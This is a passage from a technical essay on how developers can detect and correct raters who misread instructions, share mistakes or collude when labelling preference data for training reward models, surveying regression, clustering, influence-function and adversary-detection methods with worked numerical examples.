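The weight βₖ is common to all raters, and δⱼₖ is rater j's deviation from it. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes preference models with a similar structure, in which people share a set of features but weight them differently. The features describe any pair, so the method works even when no two raters judged the same comparison, as long as the developer knows who gave each label.

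In the example, the length rater has a length weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If length is the only feature in the regression, the careful rater also has a positive weight. The longer response is usually the right one, so the careful rater picks it 59% of the time, which gives a weight of ln(0.59/0.41) = 0.36. A positive length weight therefore doesn't show that a rater is applying the wrong criterion. If most raters are careful, the evidence against the length rater is that their weight is about 1.02 higher than most other raters' weights.

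A rater with few labels can deviate that far by chance, so the third step is to shrink the deviations. The developer assumes that true deviations follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation τ estimated from all the raters. If s is the standard error of one rater's raw deviation, the shrunk deviation is roughly

raw deviation × τ² / (τ² + s²).

With τ = 0.4, the length rater's deviation shrinks as follows.

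| Labels from the rater | Raw deviation | Shrunk deviation | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.16 |

Ten labels reveal almost nothing, while 200, roughly the MultiPref average, make the rater stand out clearly.

Shrinkage makes rare misreadings harder to find. *Undertone* (2026), which predicts how individuals will rate the look of images, starts from how other people's weights vary. A person's first few ratings then move their weights almost entirely in directions where other people already differ. A rater who applies a rule that nobody else uses would be hard to detect this way, so a developer should also check the raw deviations of raters with many labels.

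The last step is to compare the weights with the instructions. Instructions rarely give numerical weights, so the developer can label a few hundred comparisons and fit the same regression to those labels. Some weights should also depend on the prompt. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of conciseness, which matters more in a summary than in creative writing. A refusal should also usually win when the request is dangerous and lose when it is harmless. With a separate refusal weight for each kind of request, the developer could spot a rater who always picks the safer response because they missed an exception.

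The regression compares each rater with the others, so it cannot detect a preference they all share, such as the one for longer answers that *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports in clinical comparisons.

### Inferring the criteria from labels alone

A regression can find only the criteria that the developer thought to measure. If many raters judge the same items, an algorithm can infer the criteria from their labels. Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, built a model of this kind for yes-or-no questions about images. It represents each image as a point x in a space with a few dimensions, and each rater as a direction w and a threshold t. The probability that the rater answers "yes" is

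Φ(w · x − t),

where Φ is an S-shaped curve much like σ. Raters who judge by the same quality have similar directions, and a rater who reverses the answer has the opposite direction. The algorithm starts with the labels and nothing else. It alternates between adjusting the raters and adjusting the images until both settle.

To test it, Welinder and colleagues showed people 200 pictures of "greebles", invented creatures of two kinds that differed in both height and colour. They told some raters to go by height and others to go by colour, and collected 20 labels per picture. The model recovered the two groups and also identified a few raters whose labels were reversed. The researchers traced this to ambiguous wording in their colour instructions, which had led some people to swap the two answers. The model represented the swap by reversing those raters' directions.

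In a second experiment, 40 people looked at each of 240 photographs, most of them of ducks, geese or grebes, and said whether they could see a duck. The raters fell into roughly three "schools of thought". One group picked out only ducks, another also counted grebes, and the third counted both grebes and geese. The model labelled 75.4% of the images correctly, compared with 68.3% for a majority vote. It finds the groups but doesn't show why they differ. These raters had probably all understood the question, and some didn't know what a grebe was.

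*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) uses a simpler method, grouping raters by how often they agree. In the earlier example, two length raters would agree with each other 68% of the time and with a careful rater 55% of the time. Several length raters could therefore form a visible cluster, but a single one would have no one to cluster with. Both methods also need far more overlap between raters than most preference datasets have.

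### What's In My Human Feedback?

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for overlap by using a three-step method to find features in the text of the responses.

1. They convert each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then train a *sparse autoencoder* on the differences. This is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a handful of features. They use 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. The sign of a feature shows which response has more of it.
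2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the responses apart, for example "uses emojis". Another model then uses the description to mark which response fits it better in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep a feature only if these marks correlate significantly with its values. About 20 of the 32 features passed in an average dataset.
3. They fit a logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects the chance of being chosen, controlling for the difference in length.

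They applied this to seven datasets. In Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points. On LMArena, a website where the public votes on chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. In predicting choices, the features captured on average about two-thirds of a fine-tuned preference model's advantage over chance, but only 30% on Anthropic's data. For 5,000 comparisons with written reasons, 60% of the reasons matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

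#### Differences between raters

One of the datasets, Community Alignment, identifies its raters, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each feature's weight varied between people. Raters differed most on whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. The average weight on paragraphs was −0.37, so most people preferred lists, but the standard deviation between raters was 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. They estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. A normal distribution with this average and spread gives nearly the same figure, so the 18% is better read as an estimate for the whole pool than as a count of identified people.

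They also fitted a personal weight for this feature from up to 16 of a rater's conversations, shrinking it towards the group's weight. This improved predictions of the rater's other choices by up to 1.1%. When they had only a few conversations to learn from, choosing those in which the responses differed most in format helped. A developer who suspects a particular rater could choose comparisons for review in the same way.

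#### Relabelling unsafe choices

In the LMArena data, the refusal feature was strongest in pairs where one response correctly refused a harmful request and the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. Movva and colleagues swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small preference model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of the benchmark RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy on the benchmark's other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, did not change significantly.

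This shows that a developer can find and repair a harmful pattern without reading the whole dataset. However, the pattern was not a misreading, because LMArena's voters choose the answer they like better, and someone who votes against a refusal has followed the site's rules. The method finds *expressed preferences*, which are features that predict which response people choose. To find misreadings, a developer would also have to compare each rater's preferences with the instructions. The relabelling experiment used neither instructions nor rater identities.

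The method also does not show whether raters reward accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. A developer could use the method to learn that a rater favours confident or heavily formatted answers, but would need other evidence to learn whether the rater also checks the facts.

### Turning a rater's choices into rules

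*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) looks for rules instead of numerical weights. A language model reads individual comparisons and proposes rules that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining rule to the data, and the rules that reproduce the most choices form a short list, or "constitution".

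The method can recognise reversed preferences. Findeis and colleagues flipped every label in a set of human preferences, generated rules from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with the flipped labels 27% of the time when it chose the response it judged better, and 66% when it followed the rules. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same rules, so the method depends on a model that can follow rules that go against its usual judgements.

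They also wrote separate constitutions for two LMArena users with different tastes. Each constitution helped predict its own user's votes but not the other's. However, the users had cast only 9 and 12 votes, and the researchers tested the rules on the same votes used to produce them. With nine votes, a meaningless rule has about a 2% chance of matching at least eight.

A rule can also fit the data even if people didn't use it. In a larger test, choosing the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the LMArena choices to which the rule applied. Findeis and colleagues count this as a bias towards verbosity, but the careful rater in the earlier example, who judges only accuracy, would pick the longer response 59% of the time. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several quite different constitutions may explain the same data equally well.

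### Tracing length and flattery with influence functions

Another approach starts from the trained preference model and looks for the labels that pushed it in the wrong direction. An *influence function* estimates how a model's performance on a chosen set of examples would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence of label i = −∇L(validation)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on label i, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the validation set, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the validation set. The developer decides what "worse" means by choosing that set. A developer looking for length bias, for example, would include comparisons in which the better response is short.

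Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses in one version, and 4.17% to favour sycophantic responses in another. They then ranked the labels by influence and measured how well the ranking separated flipped labels from the rest.

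| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped | 6.56% | 4.17% |
| Comparisons in the validation set | 2,629 | 171 |
| Chance that a flipped label ranks above an unflipped one | 80% | 71% |

Other ways of scoring labels, such as the preference model's own uncertainty, reached about 60%. A validation set of just 50 comparisons was enough for accurate detection, but it had to resemble the training data. With a validation set from a different dataset, the figure fell to 62%.

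Even at 80%, most flagged labels could be unflipped, because flipped labels are rare. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, a cutoff that flags 10% of the unflipped labels would catch about 46% of the flipped ones, and three-quarters of the flagged labels would be false alarms. The most extreme scores are more reliable. Min and colleagues had people check the 100 labels in Anthropic's original data that looked most suspicious on the length test. The checkers judged 47 of them to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100.

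The method scores individual labels, but a developer who knows which rater gave each label could average the scores for each rater. In every 100 labels, the length rater from the earlier example wrongly picks the longer response 28 times, and the careful rater does so 7 times. An average over a few hundred labels could reveal this difference even if the individual scores were unreliable.

In a second experiment, Min and colleagues simulated raters who weighted the same qualities differently. "Alice", the expert, combined scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with a negative weight on verbosity. "Bob", who used other weights, labelled 8,218 comparisons, and Alice labelled 432. The researchers used influence scores to find which of Bob's labels most helped or hurt the model's performance on Alice's comparisons, and adjusted his weights accordingly. This raised Bob's agreement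 with Alice by 15.8%. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to correcting a wrong criterion, but Alice and Bob always gave a response the same score for correctness, which real raters would not. A real rater would also have to understand the correction and remember to apply it.

Results from simpler data may not carry over to preference data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding more than 90% of wrong labels on pictures of handwritten digits, with under 1% false positives, but a much less distinct separation on chest X-rays.

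### Misreading, taste or expertise

All these methods can show that a rater chooses differently from others. The rater may have misread the instructions, but may also have different tastes or know more. In the Community Alignment data, the weight raters gave to paragraphs varied with age, gender and education. Unless the instructions say which format to prefer, raters who like paragraphs and raters who like lists are both following them. In the duck experiment, a rater who could recognise a grebe would have looked unusual in a group of people who could not.

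Expertise can also change which comparisons a rater sees. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask a chatbot specialised questions, receive detailed answers full of jargon, and prefer such answers. If raters write their own prompts, what looks like a rater's preference in the regression may partly reflect the questions they asked. Assigning prompts at random removes this problem, though experts may still prefer more detail than other people.

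#### Correlated features

A weight can also point to the wrong feature. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points. The raters seem to have been penalising irrelevance, which the regression did not measure. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with the questions. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

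Measuring both features helps only if they favour different responses often enough. The table assumes that differences in the two features follow a normal distribution and that each rater judged 184 comparisons, the average in MultiPref.

| Correlation between the features | Comparisons where they conflict | Conflicts in 184 comparisons | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 92 | 1× |
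| 0.45 | 35% | 65 | 1.3× |
| 0.9 | 14% | 26 | 5.3× |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 8 | 50× |

The second row matches the length rater in the example. If length and number of list items had a correlation of 0.99, that rater's labels would hardly show which of the two the rater was using. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend targeted changes to the responses. A developer could pad an answer without adding information, or turn a list into a paragraph, and see whether the rater's choice changes.

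#### Asking the rater

Edited responses can show which feature a rater responds to, but not whether the rater thinks the instructions require it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) offers a way to ask the rater. After each choice, its system describes the preferences it has inferred in plain language and lets the person confirm, remove or change them. In an experiment on moral dilemmas, letting people confirm or remove these inferences improved predictions of their other choices by 4.5 percentage points. With films, it did not improve predictions, although people still preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes. A rater who agrees with a description may therefore just find it plausible, much as the participants in Wu's experiment defended choices they had not made.

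Records of how raters read do not help much either. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that pairs of raters who disagreed had read about the same share of the words as pairs who agreed, so skimming alone does not identify a rater who judges by length.

A stronger test is to explain the criterion again and refit the regression on new labels. Suppose the length rater's weight falls from 1.39 to the careful rater's 0.36. With 100 labels before the explanation and 100 after it, that fall is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A misreading would explain the change well, especially if the rater can say what they had thought the instruction meant. If the weight doesn't change, the rater may have a firm preference for long answers, or may be unable to judge accuracy and use length as a substitute. Comparisons about facts the rater is known to understand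 would help separate these two explanations.

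## When many raters share a misreading, or collude

Most of the methods so far flag raters who differ from their colleagues, so they can fail when one source misleads many people at once. If a trainer explains an instruction wrongly to a whole class, the raters who misread it will agree with one another, and those who read it correctly will look like outliers.

Vague instructions can have the same effect. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) classes insufficient guidance mainly as a problem of accuracy rather than consistency, because it leads annotators to produce labels that differ from the intended ones. One participant gave the example of annotators who mark only facial features when they should mark the entire head. If a whole team does this, its labels will be wrong even though they agree with each other.

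### Seven raters against three

Suppose the instructions ask for the more complete response and define "complete" as answering every part of the question. A trainer tells seven of ten raters that "complete" means "longer". The two rules favor different responses in 30% of comparisons, and nobody makes any other mistakes. The table shows what happens as more raters are taught the wrong definition.

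| Raters who judge length | Average agreement between raters | Average accuracy of a rater | Accuracy of the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 86% | 91% | 100% |
| 7 | 86% | 79% | 70% |
| 10 | 100% | 70% | 70% |

Agreement is the same with three misreaders as with seven, but the majority label is always right with three and wrong 30% of the time with seven. As the mistake spreads from seven raters to ten, agreement rises to 100% while accuracy falls.

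If seven of the ten raters misread the instructions, a developer who scores raters against the majority label would give those seven 100% and the other three 70%. A rule that drops anyone below 80% would then remove the three people who followed the instructions. The remaining raters would agree perfectly, but 30% of their labels would be wrong. The Dawid–Skene model, starting from majority votes, would also treat the misreaders' labels as correct and rate the other three as less accurate.

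*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites evidence that managers tend to treat all low-agreement labels as rater errors, when widespread low agreement more likely means that the task is ambiguous or impossible. Filtering out raters does not fix such a task.

### When most people misclassify a galaxy

Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015), in *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, studied a crowd whose majority was often wrong. Volunteers in the Galaxy Zoo 2 project classify images as showing a smooth galaxy, a disk or an artifact. The data covered 2.5 million answers from 46,000 people about 91,000 images. On 23% of the images, the majority of 20 volunteers disagreed with the reference answer. The mistakes depended on what was in the image. For example, majority votes identified too few smooth galaxies over much of the range of galaxy sizes.

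These errors probably came from how galaxies look rather than from the instructions, but they affect a vote in the same way as a shared misreading. Kamar and colleagues compared five models of these errors.

| Model | Assumption about errors |
|---|---|
| Worker bias | Each person has their own confusion matrix |
| Population bias | Everyone has the same confusion matrix |
| Hybrid bias | Each person's errors are a mixture of the shared matrix and their own |
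| Task-dependent population bias | Everyone has the same matrix, but it changes with the features of the image |
| Task-dependent hybrid bias | Each person's errors are a mixture of that changing matrix and their own |

In the last model, the probability that person w gives answer k when the truth is t and the image has features x is

m_w S(t, k; x) + (1 − m_w) C_w(t, k).

C_w is the person's own confusion matrix, and S is the shared one, which a logistic regression calculates from 52 measurements of the image. The weight m_w is high for people who have given few answers, so the model relies on the shared matrix until it has learned their individual habits.

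A shared matrix that depends on features can overrule a majority. Suppose expert labels show that raters pick the longer response 95% of the time when it is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong, and that it is right in 70% of comparisons. On a new comparison, seven of ten raters pick the longer response. If their choices are independent, the two possibilities have relative weights of

- longer response is right: 0.7 × 0.95⁷ × 0.05³ ≈ 0.00006
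- shorter response is right: 0.3 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ ≈ 0.00067.

The shorter response therefore has a 92% probability of being right, even though it lost the vote. If the longer one had been right, nearly everyone would have picked it.

Kamar and colleagues tested the models on sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images. They gave the models reference answers for up to half of each set and measured accuracy on the other half. With some reference answers, the two task-dependent models outperformed all the others, including majority voting and Dawid–Skene. In one run with 1,000 images and 500 reference answers, majority voting was right 76% of the time and the task-dependent hybrid model 94%. The hybrid model corrected 75% of the majority's errors and added only one new error.

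Increasing the number of volunteers per image beyond three made the task-dependent models more accurate, but it made Dawid–Skene and several other models without features less accurate.

The 94% may overstate the model's performance. Kamar and colleagues explain that the true classifications came from a procedure experts had written by hand to correct the volunteers' bias, using features such as galaxy size. A model with access to the same features may have partly relearned that procedure. Independent expert judgements would have been a harder test.

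The researchers also looked for ways to use fewer expert labels. On sets of 100 images, accuracy improved faster when experts labeled the images the model was least certain about than when they labeled random ones. Choosing images by estimating how much each label would reduce uncertainty across the whole set took more computation and did no better. In preference data, choosing by uncertainty alone is risky because a model is usually most certain where all the raters agree, and they may agree on a mistake. A developer should therefore also send experts some random comparisons.

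### Communities of raters

When a misreading affects only some raters, their similar mistakes can reveal them as a group. *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2014) extends a Bayesian version of Dawid–Skene to look for such groups. In the model, each worker belongs to one of a few communities, each with its own confusion matrix, and each worker's matrix is a slightly altered copy of their community's. The algorithm estimates the communities, their members and the correct labels together, and picks the number of communities that best explains the data.

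Two of their four datasets closely resemble preference data. Workers compared two lists of search suggestions, or two pages of search results, side by side and either chose the better one or said they had no preference. The model found the same four communities in both datasets.

| Community | Search suggestions | Search results |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 28% | 4% |
| Mostly accurate | 12% | 15% |
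| Nearly always picks a side | 29% | 47% |
| Nearly always says "no preference" | 31% | 34% |

The last community may have shared a misreading of the threshold, thinking that workers should pick a side only when the difference was large. They may also have been saving effort. The confusion matrix is consistent with both explanations.

Communities help mainly because the model can use information from similar workers when a worker has few labels. With small amounts of data, the community model's accuracy was up to 8.4% higher than the next-best method's on search results and up to 7.5% higher on suggestions. With all the labels for the test items, the same Bayesian model without communities was slightly more accurate on both datasets, at 72% against 71% and 99% against 97%.

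A developer can compare a community's membership with staff records to find out why the community exists. Suppose 20 of 100 raters form a community and 25 of the 100 attended the same training session. About five of the 20 would have attended by chance. If 16 did, the session is a likely explanation.

| What members have in common | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training session | The trainer made a mistake or used an outdated example | Slides, recordings and practice answers |
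| Language | The translation changed the meaning | An independent translation back into the original language |
| Vendor | The vendor wrote its own summary or test | The material that raters actually saw |
| Starting date | The instructions changed | Which version each rater read |
| Nothing on record | The wording is ambiguous, or members have similar tastes | Members' own explanations of the rule |

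A match isn't proof, because raters in different languages usually judge different responses. A developer should therefore give all groups some of the same comparisons, translated where necessary. Confusion matrices can also miss a wrong criterion, as they did with the rater who judged by length. Grouping raters by their regression weights would work better in that case.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing* (2014) proposes using the biases of such clusters to write a better task description. It also reports that a model that gave all raters in a cluster the same confusion matrix produced many clusters, some of them nearly identical. Letting raters within a cluster vary a little makes it easier to see which clusters really differ.

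### Penalties for disagreement

People who collude also make similar mistakes, but they may try to hide it. In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) looked for adversaries by assuming that most workers are honest, so adversaries' labels will be unusual. They did not assume any particular pattern of cheating.

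Their *soft penalty* counts only tasks on which raters disagree. On each of these tasks, a rater's penalty is 1 divided by the number of raters who gave the same label, and the rater's score is their average penalty. If one rater in ten mistakenly judges length, that rater scores 1 and the others each score 1/9. If seven do, they each score 1/7 and the three correct raters each score 1/3, so the developer would remove the correct raters first.

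A second version, the *hard penalty*, gives each side of every disputed task one full penalty and spreads the penalties as evenly as possible among the workers on that side. With 300 disputed comparisons, each of the seven would receive about 43 penalties and each of the three would receive 100. This version is harder for sophisticated adversaries to manipulate, but it also depends on an honest majority.

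Jagabathula and colleagues tested both versions on five real datasets with six ways of combining labels. Using the hard penalty to remove up to ten workers improved accuracy by an average of 6.6 percentage points (a relative gain of 9.8%). Much of this gain came from one algorithm, KOS, which suits datasets in which every worker labels the same number of tasks.

| Method of combining labels | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
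|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 78.8% | 81.7% |
| Dawid–Skene for two labels | 79.1% | 81.8% |
| KOS | 60.9% | 79.3% |

These figures also use the number of removals that worked best for each dataset, which a developer without known answers couldn't identify. Across different numbers of removals, the hard penalty matched or improved accuracy in 70% of cases.

Some of the removed workers had given almost every task the same label, and others had given labels unrelated to the truth. A third group was accurate on one kind of item but not the other, for example on positive tweets but not negative ones. Jagabathula and colleagues thought these workers might have had a different view of a subjective question, but a penalty for unusual labels can't distinguish them from cheats.

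They also proved that adversaries who know the honest workers' labels can sometimes make themselves indistinguishable from an equal number of honest workers, even if the honest workers never make mistakes. Any method that uses only the labels would then have to guess which group was honest. Collecting more honest labels per task reduces the number of tasks that a given number of adversaries can corrupt in this way.

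### Mistakes that coincide

Agreement rates contain more information about collusion than a count of disagreements. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, start from a formula for how often two workers agree. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂,

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂ + 2 × covariance.

The covariance measures how much the two raters tend to be wrong on the same tasks. For independent raters it is zero, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Two of the raters who judge length are each wrong on 30% of comparisons. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree 58% of the time. But they are wrong on the same comparisons, so the covariance is 0.21 and they agree 100% of the time.

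Shared misreadings and collusion are hard to detect because the developer observes only the raters' agreement. Kleindessner and Awasthi proved that the error rates and covariances have a single solution if at least n/2 + 2 of n raters make independent mistakes, have the same error rate on every task, and are right more than half the time. The developer doesn't need to know which raters these are, and almost half the raters can collude in any way. If only half the raters meet these conditions, two solutions can fit equally well, each with a different half as the reliable one.

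With ten raters, the method needs seven reliable ones. If the longer response is taken to be always right, the seven raters in the example who judge length make no mistakes, so they satisfy the conditions perfectly. The method would therefore identify them as reliable and give the three correct raters an error rate of 30%.

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, use the whole table of agreement rates. If honest workers follow the Dawid–Skene model, the agreement between workers i and j is

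Σₜ πₜ Σₖ Cᵢ(t, k) Cⱼ(t, k),

where πₜ is the share of tasks with true label t. With two possible labels, four numbers per worker determine every agreement rate among honest workers, however many there are. Colluders' agreement with one another doesn't have to fit this structure. The algorithm fills in missing agreement rates, removes isolated irregularities, and divides the workers into two groups according to whose rows in the table can be reconstructed from one another's.

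This *second-moment method* doesn't show which group is honest. The developer can assume that the larger group is honest, or name one trusted worker and choose that worker's group. Naming a trusted worker can work even when most workers are adversaries, if there are more than four honest workers for a two-label task, or more than nine for a three-label task.

In simulations with 60 workers and three labels, the method detected adversaries almost perfectly when they gave the same wrong answers to some tasks and correct answers to the rest. It was less reliable when they made ordinary mistakes on the other tasks. If these adversaries corrupted only a few tasks, the method put everyone in one group and missed them. Traganitis and Giannakis also added simulated adversaries to six real datasets, and the version with a trusted worker was usually the most accurate of the methods they compared.

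### Who gets flagged

The methods test for different things, so a rater can pass one and fail another. The table gives the likely results for ten raters who choose between two responses.

| Raters | Penalties | Kleindessner and Awasthi | Second-moment method with one trusted rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reversed rater | Flagged | High estimated error rate | Probably grouped with the honest raters, because the mistakes are independent |
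| Three raters who share a wrong criterion | Flagged | Mistakes that coincide | Probably separated |
| Seven raters who share a wrong criterion | Not flagged | Identified as reliable | Unreliable result, because only three raters are honest |
| Three correct raters outnumbered by those seven | Flagged | Higher estimated error rate | Unreliable result, for the same reason |
| Three colluders | Flagged unless they are sophisticated | Mistakes that coincide | Separated unless they corrupt few labels |
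| Three raters who share an unusual but legitimate opinion | Flagged | Mistakes that coincide | Probably separated |

In four of these rows, three raters differ from the other seven. The three may be misreaders, colluders, people with a different opinion, or the only ones who followed the instructions. A developer who automatically removes flagged raters would treat all four cases the same way.

### How many expert labels settle the question

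Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, explain why a developer needs some judgements of its own when fewer than half the raters may be reliable. An unreliable group can produce labels with the same statistical pattern as the reliable group's, so only outside information can separate the two. Their method uses the rough agreement among reliable raters, who should form one large cluster. If at least 30% of raters are reliable, at most three separate clusters can be that large. The developer checks each against a few of its own ratings and keeps the one that matches best.

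The number of ratings the developer has to provide grows with the precision required, but not with the number of raters or items. Halving the tolerated loss of quality takes about four times as many ratings. Steinhardt and colleagues collect the developer's ratings after everyone else has finished, so adversaries cannot adapt to them.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) give a more general rule in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. The number of verified examples needed to choose among m candidate answers is proportional to the logarithm of m, so 16 candidates need roughly four times as many examples as two. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves that a small amount of verified data can also make it possible to train a simple type of classifier on labels from a mostly adversarial crowd.

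With only two groups, a developer can calculate the number of expert labels needed in the same way as for the Dawid–Skene model's two mirror-image solutions. Suppose an expert judges only comparisons on which the groups' majorities differ, and the developer sides with the group the expert supports more often. The table shows how many labels keep the chance of choosing the wrong group below 1%.

| How often the expert supports the correct group | Expert labels needed |
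|---|---|
| 90% | 5 |
| 80% | 13 |
| 70% | 31 |
| 60% | about 130 |

Five to 31 labels are therefore enough if the comparisons are fairly clear. Liu and colleagues note that when most comparisons are close calls, it takes many expert labels to tell a careful rater from a careless one. Choosing between groups is easier because a majority vote within each group removes most individual slips, and because the developer can skip comparisons the groups agree on. If the expert judged random comparisons in the example with seven misreaders, only 30% would help, so getting five useful labels would take about 17.

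The expert must not share the misreading. Someone who attended the faulty training session would confirm the trainer's mistake, so the labels should come from the people who wrote the instructions. If two of them often disagree when working separately, the instruction itself may be ambiguous.

When all ten raters share the misreading, there are no disputed comparisons to check, so the expert has to judge a random sample of comparisons on which everyone agrees. If the misreading changes 30% of the raters' labels, an expert who checks nine comparisons has a 96% chance of including at least one whose label it changed. If it changes only 5%, the expert needs to check 59 for a 95% chance. A single disagreement between the expert and the raters on a close comparison proves little, but several clear ones that all favor the longer response would point to the trainer's mistake.

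## Correcting the labels, the raters and the instructions

When the checks point to a misreading, the developer has to decide what to do about the rater's existing labels and future work. If several raters made the same mistake, the instructions may need correcting too. Each of these remedies works for some errors but makes others worse.

| Correction | Works when | Damage if the diagnosis is wrong |
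|---|---|---|
| Ask and clarify | The rater acted in good faith and is still working | Small, though a leading question can talk an accurate rater out of the right rule |
| Flip the labels | The rater reversed the question nearly every time | Turns an 80% accurate rater into a 20% accurate one |
| Reweight | The developer can estimate each rater's accuracy | Mutes accurate raters who disagree with the majority |
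| Drop | The labels say little about the intended quality, and other raters covered similar material | Removes correct labels, sometimes most of a language or a viewpoint |
| Relabel | The new raters understand the rule | Pays a second time for the same mistake |
| Use a noise-corrected loss | Errors are random and the developer knows their rate | Enlarges errors that follow a pattern |
| Rewrite the instructions | Many raters share the misreading | Makes old and new labels hard to compare |

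### Asking the rater first

Asking a rater how they understand the task takes a few minutes and can settle questions that the labels leave unresolved. An open question, such as "What makes one response better than the other in this task?", reveals more than "You do know that you should pick the more harmful one?", because almost anyone would say yes to the second. The developer can then quote the relevant sentence of the instructions and give the rater new test comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues routinely had such conversations with their raters.

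A clarification improves only the labels that come after it, so the developer should record its date. If a rater reverses 600 labels before the clarification and gives 400 correct ones after it, flipping all 1,000 would make the 400 correct labels wrong.

### When to flip

Suppose a rater has answered 60 test comparisons. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of accuracies that fit the result reasonably well.

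| Answers that match | Plausible accuracy | Plausible accuracy after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 60 | 16% to 37% | 63% to 84% |
| 27 of 60 | 33% to 58% | 42% to 67% |

The first rater's labels should be flipped only after a check confirms that the errors are true reversals, but the evidence for flipping is strong. The whole interval for the rater's accuracy lies below 50%, and someone guessing at random would match 15 or fewer answers only about once in 15,000 attempts. If the rater's accuracy is 25%, flipping 1,000 labels raises the number of correct ones from 250 to 750.

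The second interval includes 50%, and a rater guessing at random would match 27 or fewer answers about a quarter of the time. If the rater's true accuracy is 58%, flipping the labels lowers it to 42%. Even if the true accuracy is 45%, the flipped labels are right only 55% of the time and carry very little information. Telling 45% from 50% would take about 385 test comparisons, which would probably cost more than the labels are worth. The developer would do better to leave these labels out, explain the task again and retest the rater.

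### Why flipping cannot repair a wrong criterion

In the earlier example, a rater picks the longer response 80% of the time, but it is the right one in 65% of comparisons. The developer could flip all or only some of this rater's labels.

| Treatment | Longer response is right | Shorter response is right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the labels alone | 80% | 20% | 59% |
| Flip all of them | 20% | 80% | 41% |
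| Flip only picks of the longer response | 0% | 100% | 35% |
| Flip only picks of the shorter response | 100% | 0% | 65% |

The last row has the highest accuracy but may be the worst training data, because every label now marks the longer response as better. No other rule for flipping labels would help, because this rater picks the longer response equally often whether or not that response is accurate. Once the two lengths are known, the rater's pick adds no information about accuracy.

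A badly balanced test can make this rater look reversed. If the accurate response is the shorter one in all 60 test comparisons, the rater will match about 12 answers, and a developer who then flips the rater's labels will reduce the labels' accuracy from 59% to 41%. Balancing the test by length, as described earlier, would prevent this mistake.

### Reweighting, dropping and relabelling

When several raters judge the same comparison and make independent errors, the best weight for a vote is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. That gives 1.39 for a rater who is right 80% of the time, zero for one who guesses at random and −1.39 for one who is right 20% of the time. The negative weight flips the vote. Schemes that allow only positive weights, such as the second stage of Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, can't flip votes this way.

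Giving raters less weight can also limit the harm when they apply the wrong criterion. In the earlier example, a close comparison came out in the wrong order once more than 18% of raters judged length. If 20% of raters do so and the developer halves their weight, their effective share falls to 11%. This restores the correct order, but the gap between the scores is still too small.

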